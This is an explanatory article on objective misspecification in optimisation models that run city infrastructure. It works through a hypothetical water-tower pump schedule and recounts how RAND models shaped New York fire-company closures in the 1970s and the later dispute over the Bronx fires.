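# Objective misspecification in the algorithmic control of city infrastructure

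## How infrastructure controllers are given objectives, and how the objectives can be wrong

Objective misspecification is a fault in the goal that people set for an automated system, rather than in how well the system pursues it. In city infrastructure the goal is nearly always to minimize or maximize a number, such as minutes of response time, hours of delay or the cost of fuel. Since the late 1960s cities and utilities have used computer models with such goals to place fire companies, time traffic signals, release water from reservoirs, route school buses and schedule electricity. Sometimes the number was the wrong one, and people came to harm even though the model worked as its builders intended. In other cases critics blamed the number when something else was at fault.

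A "controller" here is any model or program whose output sets, or largely decides, how an infrastructure system runs. This includes programs that act every second and programs that a planning department runs once a decade, provided the department largely follows the output.

Most controllers are built around an optimisation model with four parts. The decisions are the things an operator can change, such as which pumps run in which hour. The objective function is the quantity that the model minimises or maximises. The constraints are limits that a solution must respect, even if this makes the objective worse. The prediction is an estimate of what each decision will do, such as how much the water in a tank will rise if a pump runs for an hour. *Lost in Optimisation of Water Distribution Systems*, a 2017 review by Mala-Jetmarova, Sultanova and Savic of some three decades of research, lists the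 first three as the parts of every model. The prediction is easy to forget because it often comes from a separate simulator of the pipes.

Designers can include a concern as an objective, include it as a constraint or leave it out, and the choice matters a good deal. An optimiser will sacrifice any amount of a good that is left out for any gain in its objective, however small. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this point formally for general-purpose AI. No gain in the objective will make the optimiser break a constraint. Of the water models that Mala-Jetmarova and colleagues reviewed, 84% had a single objective, probably because operators want one schedule they can use rather than a set of trade-offs to choose from. When that objective is cost, as it usually is, everything else the utility cares about must be a constraint or be left out.

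How much people still decide depends largely on how far ahead a controller plans. Planning models cover years. Analysts run them, compare the results and give those results to officials, who may adopt, change or ignore them. The best-known case is New York's use of such models in the 1970s to choose which fire companies to close. Formally, people make all the decisions when planning models are used, but those decisions are often hard to undo.

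Some pump controllers plan a day or more ahead. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) describes a German water supplier that must commit by noon to the electricity it will buy for each hour of the next day. It then chooses pumps hour by hour as actual demand becomes known, and settles any difference from its purchase at a price it learns afterwards. *Water and Wastewater Systems as Potential Distributed Energy Resources for California* (Homer, Preziuso and colleagues, 2020) describes Toronto's pump optimiser, which schedules pumping and tank levels for three days or longer and runs again if demand differs greatly from the forecast. Staff can also decide whether to follow such a schedule. At the Cucamonga Valley Water District in California, the software only gave advice, and operators who followed it cut the district's charges for peak power by 41%, according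 to *Water Sector Energy Efficiency Through an Integrated Energy Management System* (Todd, Ula and colleagues, 2020).

People choose a real-time controller's objective and constraints beforehand and can step in, but nobody approves its individual decisions. The controller in *Minimizing Pumping Energy Cost in Real-time Operations of Water Distribution Systems* (Wang, Too Yok and colleagues, 2020) chooses how many pumps to run at each station, looking ahead over a time window that moves forward with the clock. In simulation, its pumping cost was much lower than under the simple rule of switching pumps on and off at set tank levels. Homer and colleagues report that many water operators are reluctant to hand over control even though a manual override is almost always available.

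### A water tower

An imaginary town uses 1,200 cubic metres of water a day, 200 at night (10 pm to 6 am) and 1,000 in the daytime, both at a steady rate. A pump can lift up to 150 cubic metres an hour into a tower that holds 1,000. Each cubic metre takes half a kilowatt-hour to lift. Electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour at night and 30 cents by day, so lifting a cubic metre costs 5 cents at night and 15 cents by day.

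The utility used to keep the tower full by pumping water as fast as the town drew it. That cost €10 for the night and €150 for the day. Now it installs a model. The decisions are *N* and *D*, the cubic metres it pumps at night and by day, and *S*, the amount in the tower at 10 pm. The objective is the daily bill in euros:

minimise 0.05 *N* + 0.15 *D*

The tower must not overflow at dawn, so *S* + *N* − 200 ≤ 1,000. Its volume must never fall below zero. It must also end the day at least as full as it began, so *N* + *D* ≥ 1,200. *Polyhedral Relaxations for Optimal Pump Scheduling of Potable Water Distribution Networks* (Tasseff, Bent and colleagues, 2022) explains that this last rule is standard in pump scheduling. Without it, a tower that started full could supply the town for the day with only €10 of pumping, but it would be empty for the next shift.

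The cheapest option is to pump all 1,200 cubic metres at night, which cuts the bill from €160 to €60. The tower is then empty at 10 pm, full at 6 am and empty again by the following evening.

Before the model was introduced, a low bill was a decent sign of a well-run utility, because leaks and worn pumps raise the bill. Under the new schedule, the bill can fall while service gets worse. Pressure at a tap depends on the height of the water above it, roughly a tenth of a bar for each metre. If the tank is ten metres deep and drains between breakfast and bedtime, the town loses about a bar of pressure, and homes on high ground notice. The bill is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Proxy failure is the harm that arises when the proxy improves while the outcome does not. A version of it occurs in real pump schedules. Mala-Jetmarova and colleagues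 describe work in which minimising pumping cost alone moved pumping to the night, when pressure in the pipes is higher, so more water leaked. When the researchers added leakage as an objective, some of the pumping moved back to the daytime.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that optimizing the measure typically helps the true goal at first, then harms it once the two diverge. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the severity of the harm depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that the dangerous case is when large gaps are frequent.

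The fire brigade has a different complaint. It plans for a fire during a power cut, when the pump has stopped and the tower is the only source of water. Hoses drawing 2,500 litres a minute for two hours need 300 cubic metres. At 9 pm under the new schedule the tower holds about 60, which the hoses alone would empty in about 25 minutes. The shortfall arose because the model leaves out the brigade's water, not because anyone at the utility judged it to be worth less than the saving. Harm is an omission when the people or effects involved appear in neither the objective nor the constraints.

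The remedy is to add a constraint that the tower must always hold at least 300 cubic metres. The controller can then draw down only 700 of the tower's 1,000 cubic metres, so it has to move 300 cubic metres of pumping back into the day.

| Schedule | Pumped at night (m³) | Pumped by day (m³) | Daily bill | Lowest level in tower (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tower full | 200 | 1,000 | €160 | 1,000 |
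| Cheapest bill | 1,200 | 0 | €60 | 0 |
| Cheapest bill, 300 m³ reserve | 900 | 300 | €90 | 300 |
| Cheapest bill, 600 m³ reserve | 600 | 600 | €120 | 600 |

The reserve costs €30 a day, or about €11,000 a year, and the utility still pays far less than before. In a small example of Goodhart's law, the first €70 of daily savings left the fire brigade's reserve intact, but the last €30 came from eliminating it.

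Putting the reserve into the objective as a penalty for each cubic metre short would be riskier. Each cubic metre of reserve costs 10 cents a day, because it moves one cubic metre of pumping from night to day. The model would therefore keep no reserve if the penalty were 9 cents and the full 300 cubic metres if it were 11 cents. Kley-Holsteg avoids this by using a mild penalty for small shortfalls and a second penalty for severe ones. The second penalty's weight is based on the most that the whole schedule could cost, so it behaves almost like a constraint.

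Engineers have long known to store water for fires. Connecticut's design guidance, *Potable Water Storage Facilities*, calls for enough storage to meet household demand and, where the system provides fire protection, fire flow as well. Denver Water designs half its storage for daily balancing and half for emergencies, including fires, according to WaterWorld's *The Water Storage Trio*. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) includes minimum storage volumes as a constraint. But water loses its chlorine as it sits in a tank, and the Connecticut guidance warns against excessive storage for that reason. A utility that adds a fire reserve without also accounting for chlorine loss may therefore create a water quality problem.

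Real savings are also much smaller than the toy's. Kley-Holsteg found that the best schedule saved up to 9% against one that ignored prices.

Suppose other towns install the same software, and each town that moves its pumping to the night raises the night price by a tenth of a cent while the day price stays the same. One town makes no visible difference. With a hundred, night power costs 20 cents, and the bill is €120 instead of the €60 that every model predicted. With 250, night power costs 35 cents, more than day power. If the models all plan using the previous day's prices, all 250 towns then switch to daytime pumping, the night price drops back to 10 cents, and a day later they all switch back. This is a feedback loop, in which the controller's decisions change the demand, behaviour or data on which its later decisions depend. Updating the price forecast from past prices will not fix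 the problem, because the towns' response to each forecast makes it wrong.

Water utilities have met a mild form of this in the markets that pay large users to adjust their demand. Homer and colleagues report that a Californian district's payments fell by half after many rival bids came in. The contractor Enbala ran a similar scheme with the utility Pennsylvania American Water, but ended it after the market filled and the price fell to nearly zero. Kley-Holsteg assumes that the supplier's decisions do not affect prices, which is reasonable for one supplier but less so as more suppliers do the same.

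Feedback can sometimes help. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German households, half of them with an electric car that charges when power is cheapest. With wholesale prices fixed in advance, the cars charged in the same hours and the peak load on the local grid rose by 260%, after allowing for the extra electricity the cars use. When Hirth let this demand raise the price, as it would if the whole country charged this way, the charging spread out and the peak rose by 5%. Of the 38 earlier simulation studies that Hirth reviewed, 34 had held prices fixed. The 5% figure assumes that electricity retailers foresee how their customers will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. It also assumes that prices respond to demand, which they do not under a tariff with a fixed low price at night. *Achieving Reliable Coordination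 of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) found that under such a tariff, cars starting together at midnight produced new spikes, on several days higher than the peaks from unmanaged charging.

### Two things that look like a wrong objective

Proxy failure, omission and feedback loops are the three kinds of misspecification. Two other sources of harm produce the same headlines.

Model error is a wrong prediction of what an action will do. In the example without the other towns, and with the 300 cubic metre reserve back in the model, a hot day might lead people to water their gardens, so that the town draws 1,300 cubic metres instead of 1,000. If nobody revises the schedule, the tower is empty at 10 pm, with the reserve used up, even though the objective and constraints were what the utility and the brigade wanted. A better forecast, a wider margin or a fresh run of the model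 at noon would help, but rewriting the objective would not. In Kley-Holsteg's experiments, the water demand forecast had the largest effect on the quality of a schedule, while better forecasts of electricity prices added comparatively little. That study also allows for forecast error by setting the tank's minimum level to cover an hour without pumping, at the average demand of the worst 5% of forecast cases. The formula includes only customers' demand, so a utility that owes water to a fire brigade would have to add that amount.

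A contested objective states what the decision-maker wanted, but others it affects reject it. Suppose the brigade asks for 600 cubic metres, and the council decides to spend the extra €30 a day on something else. The brigade may be right, but nobody mismeasured or forgot anything. The two sides want different things, so an engineer cannot settle the disagreement by correcting the model.

### Finding the cause

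To tell these causes apart, we can change one element at a time, hold the rest fixed, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Suppose a house burns down at 9 pm during a power cut because the hoses ran dry under the original schedule, which kept no reserve. The tower would still have been nearly empty if the model had had a perfect forecast of demand, or if the other 249 towns had not existed. With a reserve, the hoses would have had water, so the cause was the omission of the reserve.

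The test can fail to distinguish a contested objective from an omission, because changing the objective can remove the harm in both cases. If the council had chosen 600 cubic metres, for example, some fire might have gone differently. A second test is whether the decision-makers would have changed the objective themselves if they had seen its effect beforehand. A utility that would have changed it had overlooked something. The council saw the brigade's figures and declined to change its objective, so the disagreement there is about values or money.

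When a case has several causes, changing one thing at a time can mislead. In the fire on the hot day, the model has no reserve and the forecast is 300 cubic metres too low. If only the forecast is corrected, the model still plans to finish the day with the tower empty, and at 9 pm the tower holds at most about 80 cubic metres. If only the reserve is added, the unexpected demand uses it up, which again leaves about 80. Neither change alone saves the house, so a careless investigator could wrongly rule out both the objective and the forecast as causes. Making both changes puts 300 cubic metres in the tower. When no single change removes the harm, the next step is to test changes in pairs.

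This is arithmetic for the tower, but for a real city it requires estimating what would have happened in a hypothetical year, and the answer is only as reliable as the evidence for that estimate.

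## How models chose which New York fire companies to close, 1968–1978

Between 1963 and 1968 the number of fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the fire department's resources stayed almost constant. The department had about 375 companies, each a crew with its own vehicle. Engine companies pump water, and ladder companies carry ladders and rescue gear. The busiest companies made more than 8,000 runs a year, nearly one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's administration turned to the RAND Corporation for help, a research organisation that had grown out of work for the US Air Force. The city and RAND formed a partnership, the New York City-RAND Institute, which studied the fire department from January 1968 until the institute closed in September 1975. Green and Kolesar (2004) give a detailed history of the project in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management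 Science*. Kolesar helped to build the models, so this is an insider's account.

The institute first worked on communications, because everyone assumed that the department needed a new high-tech system. The analysts found a simpler bottleneck in Brooklyn, where one person at a time decided which companies to send. Swersey (1971), in *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection*, calculated that the delay rose steeply above about 25 alarms an hour and exceeded three minutes at 30. Giving each half of the borough its own decision-maker largely solved the problem. The team then persuaded the department that deployment mattered more: how many companies the city needed, where to put them, and how many to send to each alarm.

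### Response time as a proxy

The analysts began with a simulation because testing new policies on real fires would have been dangerous. Their program generated alarms at random across the Bronx, placed the companies at their actual firehouses and recorded how long each took to arrive. Its first practical use was in labour negotiations, in which the unions wanted more companies to relieve their overworked members and management wanted to send fewer companies to each alarm from a street box. The department normally tried to send three engines and two ladders to these alarms.

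In the simulation, extra companies reduced the workload less than expected. Many alarms had been getting fewer than the standard five companies because the rest were busy, and the new companies were sent to make up the shortfall. Sending only two engines and one ladder brought the first companies to the scene sooner, because more companies were free, but a third engine took longer to arrive when a fire needed one. Adding a few companies at night as well made every engine and ladder arrive sooner on average, including the third engine. The department adopted this combination, which grew into a policy called adaptive response, under which dispatchers sent fewer companies to alarms that seemed less likely to be serious. The analysts had developed an elaborate probabilistic version, but in practice dispatchers used ranked lists of high-priority alarm boxes.

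All these comparisons used response time, although Swersey gives the department's primary objective as minimising loss of life and property. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) openly discuss using "internal" measures of performance (response times and the share of time that companies were free) as proxies for "global" ones (deaths, injuries and damage). Every alarm yields a response time, but deaths are so rare that a simulation would struggle to show whether one policy caused more of them than another.

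The team presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown", in the words of a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012) in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*. At least one member, Edward Ignall, wanted to measure the effect. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, describe a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which he proposed comparing property damage with the distance companies had travelled. The Wallaces, the models' best-known critics, treat the memo as proof that the team knew it had not validated its proxy. The memo also lists fair reasons why the check was hard, such as not knowing how long a fire had burned before anyone noticed it.

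RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) made a check of this kind using 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970. It counted a fire as serious if more than 15% of the building's contents were destroyed, and estimated that 3% to 7% of fires were already serious when the companies set out. The share that were serious on arrival rose with distance in nine of the ten cases examined, typically by about 5% for each extra mile in frame and other non-fireproof buildings. The proxy was therefore related to severity in the expected direction, but the effect looks small, and the result came five years after the first closures. The study also covered only how far a fire had grown when help arrived, not whether enough companies then came to fight it.

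### The square-root law

A simulation was too cumbersome for the question of how many companies each part of the city needed. The tool that the team used most for this was a single formula. Suppose that a region of *A* square miles has *N* companies free to respond, evenly spaced, so that each looks after *A*/*N* square miles. Picture that patch as a square with the firehouse in the middle and streets parallel to its sides. The average trip covers a quarter of the side going east or west and another quarter going north or south. That makes half the side, and the side is the square root of *A*/*N*:

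*D* = 0.5 √(*A*/*N*)

Quadrupling the number of companies therefore halves the average distance. Real firehouses do not form a perfect grid, and Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, gives a measured constant of about 0.55 instead of 0.5. Some companies are also out at any moment. If the department assigns *M* companies to the region and *b* of them are busy on average, the working version is:

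*D* = 0.55 √(*A*/(*M* − *b*))

The number of busy companies is the alarm rate multiplied by the company-hours an average alarm takes up. The derivation assumes an endless region with calls spread evenly, but tests against the simulation and real data showed that the formula worked well in much messier conditions, provided more than about two companies were free on average. The formula estimates an average for a whole area, so it cannot show which firehouse to close or which streets would wait longer.

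To convert distance into travel time, the team needed to know how fast fire engines travel, which nobody in the department knew. In the summer of 1971 they gave stopwatches to 15 units and collected about 2,000 timings. On trips shorter than 0.38 miles, vehicles never reach cruising speed, and the time in minutes is about 2.10 √*D*, where *D* is the distance in miles. On longer trips it is about 0.65 + 1.70 *D*. Wallace and Wallace object that eleven of the 15 units were in lower Manhattan and that none was an engine. This is a fair objection to the New York sample, but Walker reports that similar experiments in several other cities produced much the same curve.

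The formula also shows why adaptive response and closures went together. Take a region of four square miles with 16 engine companies, of which eight are busy on average. If dispatchers send two engines to each alarm instead of three, and each stays as long as before, the number busy falls to about five. The average distance drops from 0.39 miles to 0.34. The department could then disband two companies and still have a shorter average distance than it started with. The Wallaces say that internal institute documents described reduced responses as a way to close companies in poor neighbourhoods.

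### Equal times or the fewest minutes lost

By 1974 the fire department had divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them into seven hazard classes. The classes included valuable commercial districts, fireproof high-rise offices, dense high-hazard housing, and streets of one- or two-storey frame houses. Officials then removed companies from regions where response times were shorter than in other regions of the same class.

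Suppose two regions of the same class each cover four square miles. The busy one has the 16 companies just described, with eight out on average. The quiet one has four companies and so few alarms that on average none is out. Leaving aside the constant, each region's score is the square root of its area divided by its number of available companies, which is 0.71 for the busy region and 1.00 for the quiet one. Lower is better, so the region with more fires appears to have better service. Moving one company from the busy region to the quiet one brings the scores closer together, at 0.76 and 0.89.

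Suppose the busy region has ten times as many fires as the other. The average that matters to fire victims counts each fire once, so the busy region gets ten-elevenths of the weight. The move worsens this average from 0.73 to 0.77. The table shows four ways to divide the same 20 companies.

| Companies in busy region | Companies in quiet region | Busy region's score | Quiet region's score | Average over all fires |
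|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 16 (at the start) | 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Equalizing the scores would take two companies from the busy region, whereas minimizing the average over all fires would give it two more. The second option would leave the quiet region with only two companies, just outside the range where the formula is reliable. In general, when two regions have the same area, the average is lowest when the number of available companies in each is proportional to the two-thirds power of its number of fires. A region with ten times as many fires would therefore have about 4.6 times as many available companies.

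The goals also conflict when the city has to disband a company. Closing one in the busy region raises that region's score by only 0.05, to 0.76, which is still better than the quiet region's. Closing one in the quiet region raises its score by 0.15. An official who wants equal times will therefore close a company in the busy region, and one who wants the lowest average time over all fires will close one in the quiet region.

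In this example, moving one company changes average travel times by only a few seconds. With Walker's constants, the average trip becomes about three seconds longer in the busy region and six seconds shorter in the quiet one, and the average trip to a fire becomes about two seconds longer. If a single move like this did serious harm, it was probably in circumstances that average travel time doesn't reflect, such as several large fires on one evening.

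Kenneth Rider, an analyst at the institute, designed a model that let officials choose between the two goals. The user enters the total number of companies and a "tradeoff parameter". The program first gives each region enough companies to handle its average workload, then distributes the rest according to the parameter. At 0 it equalises average travel times between regions. At 1 it minimises the average travel time over all incidents citywide. Very large values equalise the companies' workloads, and values between 0 and 1 give a compromise. Walker reports that an intermediate value distributed companies much as several cities already had.

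There is a reasonable case for equal response times. Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, imagines a city dividing ten companies between a busy region and a quiet one of about the same size. An eight-two split minimises total response time, which under the square-root law implies that the busy region has roughly eight times as many fires. Walker argues that people in the quiet region also pay taxes and that the city should not penalise them so severely for having few fires. A five-five split equalises coverage but overworks crews in one region and leaves those in the other idle. Walker concludes that no single answer is correct and that the department must choose.

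New York seems to have aimed for roughly equal response times within each hazard class. In December 1974 the fire commissioner, John O'Hagan, told a court that the department had used the allocation model to find areas where the average response time was disproportionately low compared with similar areas, and had then picked companies to close within them. How much this mattered in practice depends on how similar the areas were. O'Hagan said that the department had classified regions by their pattern of alarms as well as their hazards. If so, tenfold differences in fires within a class should have been uncommon. Wallace and Wallace dispute this. They attribute the classification to RAND and point out, for example, that it put East Flatbush in Brooklyn in the same class as Riverdale in the Bronx, despite large differences in housing and population density. If they are right, the method was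 biased against regions like the busy one in the example.

Preferring equal travel times is a contested objective if officials understood the trade-off and chose it. Rider's parameter made the trade-off unusually explicit, so it is hard to argue that the institute hid it. Using travel time instead of deaths and damage is a separate problem, because both ends of Rider's scale rely on travel time.

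### From regions to firehouses

RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) describes Rider's model as a first step that cannot evaluate particular locations. To evaluate them, the institute built the firehouse-siting model, which Green and Kolesar judged the simplest and most influential of its models. The user enters the position of every firehouse and alarm box and the number of alarms at each box, then proposes a change. The program finds the nearest company to each box, estimates its travel time, and prints a comparison of the current and proposed arrangements that includes average and maximum travel times, travel times to serious fires, and each company's workload.

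Planners can test arrangements of fire companies in the siting model until they find one they like, because the model does not produce a recommendation. In Trenton, New Jersey, an official used it to devise plans that were more politically acceptable than the institute's own. The institute completed the model in 1975, and it was then central to New York's closures. According to the Wallaces, the department first used Rider's model to decide which areas would lose companies. In each of those areas, it then closed the company whose removal left the lowest average travel time.

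The siting model assumes that every company is always available at its firehouse, which fitted New York badly. Walker considers the assumption reasonable if the average company is free at least 90% of the time, but a company making 8,000 runs a year would meet that standard only if its runs averaged less than seven minutes. In the busiest neighbourhoods the next-nearest company was often out as well, so the model would tend to understate what people lost when a firehouse closed. The simulation could handle busy companies, but it needed far more data.

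### What the city closed

In November 1972, with alarms down slightly and budgets tightening, the department made its first closures, disbanding six engine companies and moving seven other units. Walker calls the square-root formula the main model behind these changes, while RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says more cautiously that they rested partly on its analysis. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the project team's own account, puts the combined savings from these changes and adaptive response at more than $5 million a year. That was a little over 1% of the $375 million operating budget and about ten times what the city paid for the project. The team used the figure in a prize application, so it deserves some caution.

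Michael Maye, the president of the firefighters' union, sued in a personal capacity to stop the changes. According to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), two of the six disbanded companies and five of the seven units to be moved were in what the judge called ghetto areas. Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant together would go from 72 engines to 67. The Wallaces write that the companies affected in 1972 served poor, overcrowded neighbourhoods with many fires, but by the court's figures this was true of about half of them. At least three of the six disbanded companies, Engines 2, 31 and 32, were in midtown and lower Manhattan, according to the station-by-station record in Boucher (2018), *Fire Company Locations of New York City*.

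By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closures. The department announced eight closures that November and carried them out in mid-December. More rounds followed from 1975. Walker notes that officials used Rider's model in December 1974 and June 1975 to decide which regions would lose companies.

Published totals for the period differ, in large part because they count different things. Green and Kolesar write that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Thomson reports that the Wallaces counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975.

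Green and Kolesar do not say whether their totals include the 1972 changes, but they probably do not. The department disbanded six companies in 1972 and planned to eliminate eight in December 1974, so a total of ten could include both rounds only if it later restored at least four. If the 1972 changes are separate, the department permanently disbanded about 16 companies between 1972 and 1978. It also closed or vacated about 21 other locations, mostly, it seems, by moving companies elsewhere. The sum is 37, close to the Wallaces' 35 and to their statement that closures and permanent moves affected a tenth of the city's companies. A reader who takes "cut" to mean "abolished" would overstate the number of companies lost by a factor of about two, though the difference may not have mattered much to people living beside an empty firehouse.

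Temporary closures complicate the count further. On 2 July 1975 the department disbanded Engines 15, 26, 27, 44 and 47. Boucher lists three of them as back in service two days later and the other two by 19 July. Engine 27 closed permanently that November. A count of every closure order therefore includes Engine 27 twice, along with four companies that the city kept.

Other companies were reported closed but continued under new names. Some busy firehouses had a second crew and engine under the same number, called a second section. Boucher writes that the department disbanded the second sections of Engines 41 and 50 in early 1974, but according to a history on the website of the fire officers' union, the UFOA, they became Engine 66 and Ladder 61.

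### What the models left to people

Officials chose the number of companies to close without using a model. In Rider's program the user enters this number, and during the budget crisis it came from the mayor's office. The analysts' task was to find the closures that would do the least damage to fire protection as they measured it. The mayor by then was Abraham Beame, who had openly opposed hiring RAND when he was the city's comptroller.

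Fires and false alarms both peaked in the evening, yet the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock. The analysts proposed several ways to match crews to the hours when alarms came in, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. Such a plan might have saved money in the early morning, when few companies were needed. Without one, the main way to save on crews was to close a company for all 24 hours, including the evening peak.

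Green and Kolesar write that the fire project was more successful than the institute's frustrating work for the police partly because the fire chief saw the analysts as allies in an agenda he already had. They also write that the department sometimes took credit for the institute's successes and sometimes let it take the blame for unpopular decisions. In their account, the models influenced the closures, but some of the other considerations were overtly political.

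That influence extended to the courts. In the 1972 case the judge refused to block the changes, but noted that there was little evidence of how they would affect particular neighbourhoods. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), residents sued in the same court to stop the eight closures of December 1974. Their witnesses testified that minority residents made up 90% to 99% of the population in seven of the eight affected areas. The judge doubted that this was true of more than five, but assumed seven for the sake of argument and still ruled for the city. The department had picked the companies using "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and the judge called the concentration of closures in minority areas a "fortuitous circumstance" of applying those data.

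Neutral data cannot determine which goal to pursue. In the two-region example, the same figures lead to opposite closures depending on the goal. The judge did not address that choice, ruling that it was up to the city to decide how best to use limited resources and that a court's only task was to check for racial discrimination.

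## Did the closures cause the fires? The evidence from 1977 to 2026

The judges who let New York close fire companies in 1972 and 1974 did not have to decide how the closures would affect the neighbourhoods. By the end of the decade some of those neighbourhoods had lost much of their housing. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of the best-known book on the subject, reports that 134 of the Bronx's 340 census tracts had fewer homes in 1980 than in 1970, including 38 that had lost at least half. Since 1977 critics have blamed the closures for much of this, while people close to RAND and the fire department have defended the closures. Researchers have recently put more of the blame on landlords and their insurance.

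### The case against the closures

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace published a pamphlet against the closures in 1977 and were still arguing the case forty years later. Their argument starts with the pattern in the two-region example. The department had put companies closest together where large fires in apartment buildings were most common, so evening out response times meant taking companies from those areas. Thomson finds that 27 of the 35 cuts of the 1970s fell in the areas that most needed protection.

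The Wallaces then argue that fire had become contagious by 1968. The areas with many fires were growing, and fires inside them were becoming more frequent. Roughly, a bad fire drives out tenants and their rent, the landlord stops paying for upkeep, and the half-empty building becomes more likely to burn again and to cause the buildings next to it to decline. Abandonment seemed to spread the same way. The Wallaces cite Michael Dear's research in Philadelphia, where abandoned houses first appeared in small scattered groups that then filled in, much as a plant species spreads.

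If this is right, a fire company in the South Bronx protected buildings that might have burned the next year as well as the one on fire. The Wallaces quote a 1970 report by Charles Kirby, the division chief there, who expected recently added companies to absorb a large part of the coming rise in fires. Two years later, the department began removing companies. *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (1983) applies the idea to the 1976–1978 fires in Bushwick, Brooklyn, comparing them to a parasite that lacks the usual mechanisms for keeping its host alive.

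The argument reached academic journals because of a 1978 article in *Management Science*, in which Jan Chaiken described how other cities had adopted RAND's emergency service models. In *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), the Wallaces questioned the modellers' competence and professional responsibility. According to Thomson, who quotes the piece, they objected to the use of travel time as the main criterion and to the modellers' checking their simple models only against a simulation. They also said that the cuts had badly worsened almost every real measure of firefighting and had apparently triggered the epidemic. RAND's side answered in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces had been repeating these allegations for more than three years, and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. This is a fair complaint about the Wallaces' choice of occasion,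 but it does not show that their allegations are false.

In 2010 the journalist Joe Flood brought the argument to a much wider audience with his book *The Fires*. Penguin Random House's description of the book, *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people to the deliberate withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models. *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, makes a milder claim, that powerful people let ordinary fires burn out of control.

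Some of Flood's evidence is weak. Flood writes that one Bronx tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe points out that the census figure of 836 counts homes, and that the tract had 1,009 homes by 1980. Flood also reports that when Engine 88 lost its second section, its working fires nearly doubled. But a company that stops sharing its calls with a second crew will get busier even if no more buildings burn, and the count of working fires includes rubbish fires.

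### How much protection was lost

Wolfe is a member of the family of John O'Hagan, the fire chief and later commissioner whom Flood blames, and so is not neutral. The rebuttal is still useful because it cites annual reports, court files and a list of every company opening and closing. According to Wolfe, from 1965 to 1977 the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five, Brooklyn gained eight and lost eight, and Manhattan gained two and lost nine. Wolfe also argues that five of twelve closures that Flood singles out were moves within the same borough, four of them no more than three-quarters of a mile.

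Starting the comparison in 1965 makes the department look better, because it had opened many of these companies in the late 1960s to deal with the rise in fires. Starting in 1972 is fairer. By Wolfe's own account, between 1972 and 1975 the Bronx permanently lost the second sections of Engine 41, Engine 50 and Ladder 17 and gained Ladder 59 from Manhattan, a net loss of two companies. If the fire officers' union is right that two of the lost sections became Engine 66 and Ladder 61, the net loss is zero.

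This counts against the claim that the closures caused the Bronx fires. It is less relevant to Brooklyn and Harlem, and a borough total can also hide moves out of the borough's poorest areas. For example, one engine left a busy Bronx firehouse and became Engine 72, more than a mile away.

Counting companies also leaves out other kinds of cuts. By November 1972 the department had closed all its tactical control units, which were extra crews that worked only during the busiest hours. Wolfe lists 45 special units that the department disbanded between 1965 and 1977 and 25 that it opened. The uniformed force fell by a fifth, from 14,325 in 1970 to about 11,500 in 1975, while the number of companies fell by only 7%. According to Thomson, the department cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five in 1975. Average response time does not reflect any of these cuts,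 because an engine with four people arrives as quickly as one with five.

### When the fires rose and fell

The number of alarms nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, before the city closed any fire companies. The department then added companies and firefighters for most of the next two years. So the closures cannot have started the wave of fires, and the Wallaces themselves date the start of the contagion to four years before the closures. But the closures could have made an existing wave larger or longer.

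The table uses the fire department figures that Wolfe reproduces. The 1970 total is the sum of the figures for the four building types listed for that year.

| Year | Building fires, city | In vacant buildings | Building fires, Bronx | In vacant buildings | Civilian deaths, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 6,580 | 10,937 | 1,885 | – |
| 1970 | 47,746 | 7,024 | – | – | 310 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 11,292 | 13,738 | 4,130 | 245 |
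| 1976 | 56,810 | 12,959 | 13,996 | 4,613 | 289 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 9,750 | 12,120 | 3,473 | – |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 6,194 | 10,054 | 2,127 | – |

Building fires were flat from 1969 to 1970 and about 15% higher by 1975. This fits the Wallaces' account reasonably well, but the figures for 1971 to 1974 are missing, so it is unclear whether the rise began before or after the first closures.

Between 1969 and 1976, empty buildings accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in fires across the city and almost nine-tenths of the increase in the Bronx. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because the later figures also include deteriorated buildings that were only partly vacant. Fires in occupied Bronx buildings rose by less than 4%, though the borough lost about 303,000 people over the decade. The increase was closely linked to abandonment, which fits the Wallaces' explanation and one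 based on landlords' incentives equally well.

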